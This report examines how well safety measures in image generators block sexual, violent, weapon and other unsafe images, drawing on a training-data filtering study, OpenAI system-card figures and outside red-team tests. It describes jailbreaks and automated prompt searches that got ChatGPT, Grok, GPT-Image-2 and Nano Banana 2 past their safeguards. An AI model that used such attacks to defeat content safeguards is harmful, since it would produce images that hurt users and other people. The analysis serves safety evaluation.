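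I2P favours prompts that had already produced inappropriate images with earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, so version 2 should do somewhat better on them even without a filter. The figures for violence and hate did not fall despite this advantage, which is a further reason to doubt that the pornography filter reduced either.

### Changing only the data

A cleaner test is to train the same model several times and change only the training images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues did this with a model called PRX in *No Safe Dose* (2026). The team includes researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, TU Darmstadt and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models.

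The researchers assembled 7.94 million AI-generated pictures and used LlavaGuard to classify each as safe or as belonging to one of nine unsafe categories. It flagged 96,000, or 1.2 per cent, as unsafe. They then trained PRX on seven versions of the collection and gave each model 10,000 prompts: 1,000 harmless and 1,000 for each unsafe category. LlavaGuard also judged the images the models generated.

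| Training images | Flagged as unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million (the original collection) | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 25.5% |
| About 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Models trained on a higher share of unsafe images produced more unsafe outputs, though the effect levelled off above 5 per cent. A model trained on a million images, 9.6 per cent of them unsafe, produced clearly more unsafe outputs than one trained on the larger original collection, even though both collections contained the same 96,000 unsafe images. Training a model on 0.6 per cent unsafe images for twice as long raised its rate of unsafe outputs only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent.

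On harmless prompts, about 1 per cent of the outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, although Stability AI's stricter filter did. LlavaGuard both filtered the training data and classified the outputs, which could have exaggerated the effect, but three other detectors also flagged the fewest unsafe images after filtering.

### Results by category

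The next table breaks down the results for the full-size collections. The "weapons" category also includes substance abuse.

| Category | Share of the flagged training images | Outputs with 0% flagged | Outputs with 1.2% flagged | Outputs with 9.6% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
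| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00% | 1.35% | 1.99% |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | 1.31% | 2.29% |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36% | 0.40% | 0.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Removing all the flagged images from the original collection cut nudity by 40 per cent, sexual content by 25, weapons by 22 and violence by 9. Each category figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. When the team changed the random seeds, the overall rate for the 0 per cent model ranged from 11.4 to 20.1 per cent. (Part of that table may be miscopied, because its first row and first column are identical.)

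The team always removed or added all nine categories together, so the study does not show whether reducing one changes another. Removing all nine, including some 36,000 pictures of weapons or drugs, lowered the weapons figure by only about a fifth, so removing only the 40,000 or so sexual and nude images would presumably lower it by less.

The collections with extra unsafe images also suggest that pornography has little effect on the weapons figure. To reach 9.6 per cent at full size, the team added equal numbers of duplicates from each category. Based on the shares in the table, this multiplied the sexual and nude images by about five and more than tripled the weapons images, yet the weapons figure did not rise. However, it may already have reached its limit.

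The million-image collections avoid the problem of an altered mix, because the share of every category rises about eightfold. For these collections, Friedrich and colleagues report that nudity rose from 3.70 to 5.73 per cent and sexual content from 2.56 to 4.54. Weapons rose only from 3.42 to 4.10 per cent, and the extra weapons images alone could explain that rise. Violence did not change, although it had risen at full size, so the evidence on it is mixed. LlavaGuard also seems to give each picture only one category, so it may have counted some bloody nudes as nudity instead of violence.

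The missing experiment would take little computing. The team's original training runs averaged about 120 hours on a single high-end chip, and it has released its labels to researchers. Training once more on everything except the sexual and nude images would show directly how removing them affects the model's output of weapons and violence.

### Why guns survive the filter

Filtering had only a weak effect on generated images of weapons. This fits the expectation that a model learns to draw guns from pictures of guns, but only if many such pictures remained after filtering. They probably did, because LlavaGuard flags images that break a safety policy, and a picture of a knight with a sword or a soldier on parade may not break it.

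Friedrich and colleagues argue instead that filtering works best where the model needs to have seen something specific, such as a naked body, and worst where the harm depends on context, as with humiliation. Weapons don't fit this explanation well, because a rifle is as specific as anything in the table.

A model can also combine harmless things into an unsafe picture. If it has seen people pointing at things and people holding pistols, it may be able to draw someone pointing a pistol. This would explain why 16.6 per cent of the outputs were unsafe even without flagged training images. When the team kept only images that all four detectors classed as safe, the rate fell only to 13.6 per cent. With real photographs from the web in place of AI-generated pictures, it was 23.1 per cent.

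Changing the text encoder made more difference. After filtering, the rate fell from 16.6 to 14.7 per cent with ordinary CLIP and to 9.6 per cent with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe meanings. Encoders can therefore matter as much as filtering, which makes the comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 harder to interpret.

Later training can also undo much of the benefit. The team trained the fully filtered model further on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which the four detectors flagged as unsafe. Its unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, perhaps because the model became better at generating images in general.

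The same thing may be happening across the industry. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed roughly flat, while hate and self-harm rose most steeply. Developers may be filtering out pornography but leaving in other unsafe images, though few disclose their training data. The overall rise could also be partly because newer models follow harmful prompts more accurately.

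## What do tests of commercial image generators show, and what do their makers claim?

Commercial image generators combine several safeguards, and their makers rarely disclose the data behind each one. OpenAI publishes failure rates for nine categories of unsafe content, with no separate category for weapons or for sexualised images without nudity. Outside testers have obtained both sexual and violent pictures from current products. In one study, researchers searched for prompts that would get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and the model produced graphic violence several times as often as nudity.

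### OpenAI's figures by category

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, a language model screens each request before generation. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies and the intent behind a prompt, checks the text and any uploaded pictures, then the finished image.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table shows the results in per cent for Sunburst, one of two versions of the model, with the failure rate of the older Images 2.0 for comparison.

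| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
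| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 2.45 |
| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 | 2.08 |

Sunburst showed unsafe images at about the same low rate for sexual and violent content. It blocked nearly nine in ten sexual prompts, whereas most violent prompts led to a picture that OpenAI considered acceptable. This may be because OpenAI's policy allows a good deal of violence, in which case the low rate for violence depends partly on what OpenAI permits.

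The blocking looks less even. Among prompts that did not lead to a safe image, the system blocked 99 per cent of the sexual ones, 96 per cent of the violent ones and 78 per cent of those about wrongdoing. These shares are only a rough guide to how well the filters work, because some blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures. Still, the higher rate for sexual prompts than for violent ones is consistent with the Adversarial Nibbler competition, where filters caught nudity far more reliably than violence.

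Some of the differences may be due to chance. The percentages could come from a test with as few as 193 sexual prompts, one of which led to an unsafe image, and as few as 39 prompts about extremism. Even with no failures in 39 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 7 per cent. OpenAI warns that sample sizes vary and that its automated labels may contain errors. It also reports that none of the changes in unsafe images since Images 2.0 was statistically significant.

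A picture of a gun could fall under violence, extremism or wrongdoing, or under none of them if OpenAI considers it harmless. Sexualised images presumably count as sexual, though some might fall under "other", which includes compromising depictions of real people. These figures therefore don't show the failure rate for either kind of image.

### A high safety score with many missed images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much each layer of protection catches, but gives no results by category. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader judged that 685 broke its policy. The image check caught 598 of these and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27.

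OpenAI reports that 99.1 per cent of the outputs were safe. This figure counts every harmless image as a success, so it is a poor measure of the filters on their own. The filters missed 3.9 per cent of the images that broke the rules.

The difference is larger in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws and OpenAI has trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In this mode, 6.7 per cent of images broke the rules, compared with 22 per cent in standard mode. The filters missed an eighth of the rule-breaking images, three times the share they missed in standard mode, yet the overall safety score was slightly higher, at 99.2 per cent. A company could raise such a score by making its model draw fewer unsafe images, improving its filters, or adding easier prompts to the test.

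The measured rate of unsafe images also depends on the test. The same Images 2.0 system showed unsafe images for 1.64 per cent of prompts in the later card, nearly twice the rate in its own card. OpenAI gives results by layer in one card and by category in the other, so neither card shows whether the image check is worse at catching violence than nudity.

OpenAI points out that these rates do not apply to ordinary use, because few people write prompts like the ones in the test. But even rare failures matter when people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, the figure given in its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, Sunburst's overall failure rate of 1.09 per cent would mean about 4,400 unsafe images a week. In November 2026, Images 2.6 replaced the version in the table, and it has its own system card.

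### Policies and general assurances

Other developers' statements are harder to compare with OpenAI's table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model card for the generator also known as Nano Banana 2, states that the company followed Google's AI principles in carrying out a range of evaluations and red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This statement does not specify whether the tests covered guns.

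The clearest public commitment on sexualised imagery for Grok is X's January 2026 rule against editing real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing. It covers a type of picture that OpenAI's table does not list separately. But the rule governs what users may do, so it doesn't show how well Grok's filter blocks these pictures.

Developers' scores also depend on their own definitions of harm. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated their spring tests of election disinformation on six image generators and found that only one company had made real safety improvements. This finding may be consistent with OpenAI's failure rate of 0.35 per cent for political images, because a company may allow pictures that election researchers consider dangerous.

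### Sexual and violent images from one prompt

In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard showed the BBC that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images and graphic violence. The BBC reported that a simple prompt was enough, in a story that Capital FM carried as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. According to MyJoyOnline, the pictures included nudity and sexual posing, and the people in them were AI-generated adults.

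Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, described the results as "very gruesome, sometimes sexualised, sometimes both together". The prompt did not directly ask for gruesome or sexualised content. The failure therefore probably went beyond a single nudity or violence filter, although separate weaknesses in both could have produced the same result.

OpenAI said it had acted to stop ChatGPT from responding to the prompt this way. B2B News (2026) reports that the company described several layers of protection against content such as sexual violence, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. All three examples are sexual, although half of the problem was gore. Mindgard replied that small changes to the prompt could still produce troubling pictures.

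A month later, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same approach worked on Grok, which produced images of nude women and bloody body parts. This shared weakness does not mean that the two companies use similar safeguards.

### Nudity against other categories

*RISE* (2026) provides rates as well as examples. The researchers searched automatically for prompts that would make commercial generators break a written rule. They tried each prompt three times and counted it as a success if at least one image broke the rule. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts.

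| Category | DALL-E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Hate or dehumanisation | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 both blocked nudity much better than violence. Nano Banana 2 did worst on self-injury, where it failed on nearly half of the prompts. The older DALL-E 3 blocked violence better than nudity, so how well a generator blocks nudity doesn't reliably predict how well it blocks other content.

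These figures are only roughly comparable. People confirmed every success counted for nudity, and for self-injury on DALL-E 3. For the other figures, the researchers had people check a sample of an automated judge's positive verdicts, then multiplied the judge's rate by the share confirmed. This reduced the figure for violence on Nano Banana 2 from 54.9 to 20.9 per cent, because people rejected more than six in ten of the sampled verdicts. Annotators also disagreed more about these categories than about nudity, for example over whether a red liquid was blood.

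The effort behind each figure also varied. The nudity figures come from the later, more productive stage of the search; in the earlier stage, the rate for GPT-Image-2 was 1.5 per cent. For violence and self-injury on DALL-E 3, the researchers had to use a different language model to write the prompts. The low figures for DALL-E 3 may therefore depend partly on the choice of model.

OpenAI's own results differ for Images 2.0, which appears to be the ChatGPT version of GPT-Image-2. In its test, the failure rates for sexual content and violence were almost the same, at 2.07 and 1.93 per cent. *RISE* made three attempts per prompt, which explains part of the gap between its 19.1 per cent success rate for violence and OpenAI's figure. If the attempts were independent, that rate would correspond to about 7 per cent of single images. *RISE* also kept searching for weak points, while OpenAI used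 a fixed set of prompts. Some of the pictures that *RISE* counted as graphic violence may be allowed under OpenAI's policy.

Outside tests can also overstate how often attacks succeed. NudeNet had counted 52 per cent of an earlier attack method's prompts as successes. When the researchers rechecked the method using a judge they had calibrated against human ratings, they found only three violating images in 990 attempts. They argue that many published success rates of 30 to 50 per cent on well-defended products come mostly from such errors.

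*RISE* concentrates on female nudity because companies consistently forbid it and people can judge it fairly reliably. It has no results for weapons or clothed sexualised images. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), a summary of Ars Technica's report, is narrower still. It covers only the explicit images, even though GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 did worse on violence.

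### Safer on nudity, worse on hate

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models and found that rankings can also reverse between categories. AbsoluteReality, which hobbyists had adapted from an earlier model, produced the most explicit content but was the least likely to produce gore. Detectors flagged 45.8 per cent of the images it generated from prompts for explicit content.

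FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, showed roughly the opposite pattern. It was among the three models with the lowest rates of explicit content, between 10.4 and 10.6 per cent, but it had an elevated rate for gore and the highest rate for hate, at 18.7 per cent. Someone who chose a model by its rate of explicit content alone could easily pick the worst one for hate.

Two commercial moderation services, from OpenAI and Amazon, classified the images, and OpenAI's tends to miss self-harm. This may explain why 73.2 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images from self-harm prompts were labelled violent, but fewer than 6 per cent were labelled self-harm. How severe a model's problem with self-harm appears therefore depends on which label is used.

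The choice of model matters more when users run it themselves, because they can remove any separate filter. Black Forest Labs released another open-weight model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, in October 2026, and gen-ai.news reports that it runs on consumer graphics cards.

### Teenagers with assault rifles

In the best-known public case involving guns, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2024 about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. CNBC reported that the tool had drawn sexualised women in violent scenes and teenagers with assault rifles, and its reporters recreated such pictures. Within days, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts.

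The case shows that a mainstream product with safeguards could still draw disturbing pictures of guns. The pictures were objectionable as much for the teenagers in them as for the rifles, so a filter that only recognised weapons could not have distinguished them from a hunting advertisement. Blocking the reported prompts did not ensure that the product would handle other requests for guns safely.

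Since then, Zhang and colleagues have given weapons their own category in T2I-RiskyPrompt, but most of the eight models they compared without added defences were open. OpenAI now publishes results by category, and *RISE* tests current products for violence. Neither gives a count of unsafe weapons images from a named commercial product, which would still be useful.

### Where a failure happened

An unsafe image from a commercial product proves that its safeguards can fail, but testers can't tell which one failed because they see only the final picture. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the 27 missed images got past both the prompt check and the image check. The model had also drawn them, which its training might have prevented.

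A refusal is just as hard to interpret, because the product may have rejected the prompt or generated an image and then blocked it. In thinking mode, a harmless picture may mean the model changed the request by itself. Only the developer can switch off the safeguards one at a time to find out which happened.

Outsiders also can't tell whether protection has transferred from one category to another. If a product blocks both nudity and pistols, its developer may have trained a filter on both, written separate rules for each, or trained only on nudity and had the protection carry over to pistols. Testing for transfer requires knowing which categories the developer used in training, and companies seldom publish this.

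A safeguard that blocks one category of image but allows another has not necessarily failed. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested chatbots on photographs from collections that psychologists use to study emotion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused only nudity and erotic scenes, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also refused pictures of corpses, severe wounds and animal carcasses. GPT-4.1's filter may have failed to recognise the gore, or OpenAI may have decided to let users ask about photographs of accidents. These filters checked uploaded pictures rather than generated ones, and a company could reasonably use different rules for the two.

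### The case for testing sexual content first

Developers have good reasons to give sexual content more attention than weapons. Images of child sexual abuse are among the worst things a generator can produce, and the Grok case showed that many people will misuse a tool to sexualise others. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects only child sexual abuse images, with additional internal signals for severe subcategories. A company with limited staff could reasonably build such a classifier before a pistol detector.

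Weapons filters would also block many lawful pictures. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent of 4 billion weekly images contain a weapon and that one in 100 of those is harmful. A filter that caught 90 per cent of the harmful images and wrongly blocked 5 per cent of the other weapon images would stop 360,000 harmful images and about 2 million harmless ones a week.

Developers can also argue that their methods extend to new categories with little extra work. OpenAI's Images 2.0 is an example. A bioweapons expert judged that some of the instructions it drew were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous biological substances. OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its biological policy, applied it with its existing safety model, and tested the result on 772 images. A model that reasons about written policies may need much less new data for a weapons rule than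 PATRONUS, which needs a set of pictures for each category.

### What a broad claim still needs

These reasons justify the order in which a company works on categories, but they don't show that the later categories are safe. If weapons matter less, or if too many pictures of them are lawful, a company can say it has chosen to allow those pictures, but that choice isn't evidence that its product stops dangerous pictures of guns.

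The argument that retraining takes few resources has a similar gap, since a defence that could cover weapons may not cover them yet. Developers could do for guns what OpenAI did for biological instructions. It wrote a new policy, collected test images and measured the result, rather than assuming that its existing safety model would recognise such instructions. It reports only that the model performed about as well as its text filters.

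Users and regulators will usually take "safe" to cover everything the product's own rules forbid. A school that buys an image generator may worry more about gore and self-harm than about pornography, and it would learn little about either from a score based on nudity prompts. The same problem affects research on chatbots and other models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) criticises many evaluations for covering only a narrow class of attacks or a limited set of risks, which makes it hard to tell how safe a model is overall.

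This criticism applies less to OpenAI than to most academic work, because OpenAI tests many categories and publishes the results for each. Its overall figure can still mislead because, like UCE's average, it depends on the mix of prompts. A customer who wants to know about guns or lingerie also has to guess which category covers them.

Adding those rows would take little work, and a company that can easily retrain its defence for a new category could do it. If about 300 varied weapons prompts produced no unsafe images, the company could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind was below 1 per cent. It would first have to write down which pictures of weapons it considers unsafe, which is probably harder than running the prompts.
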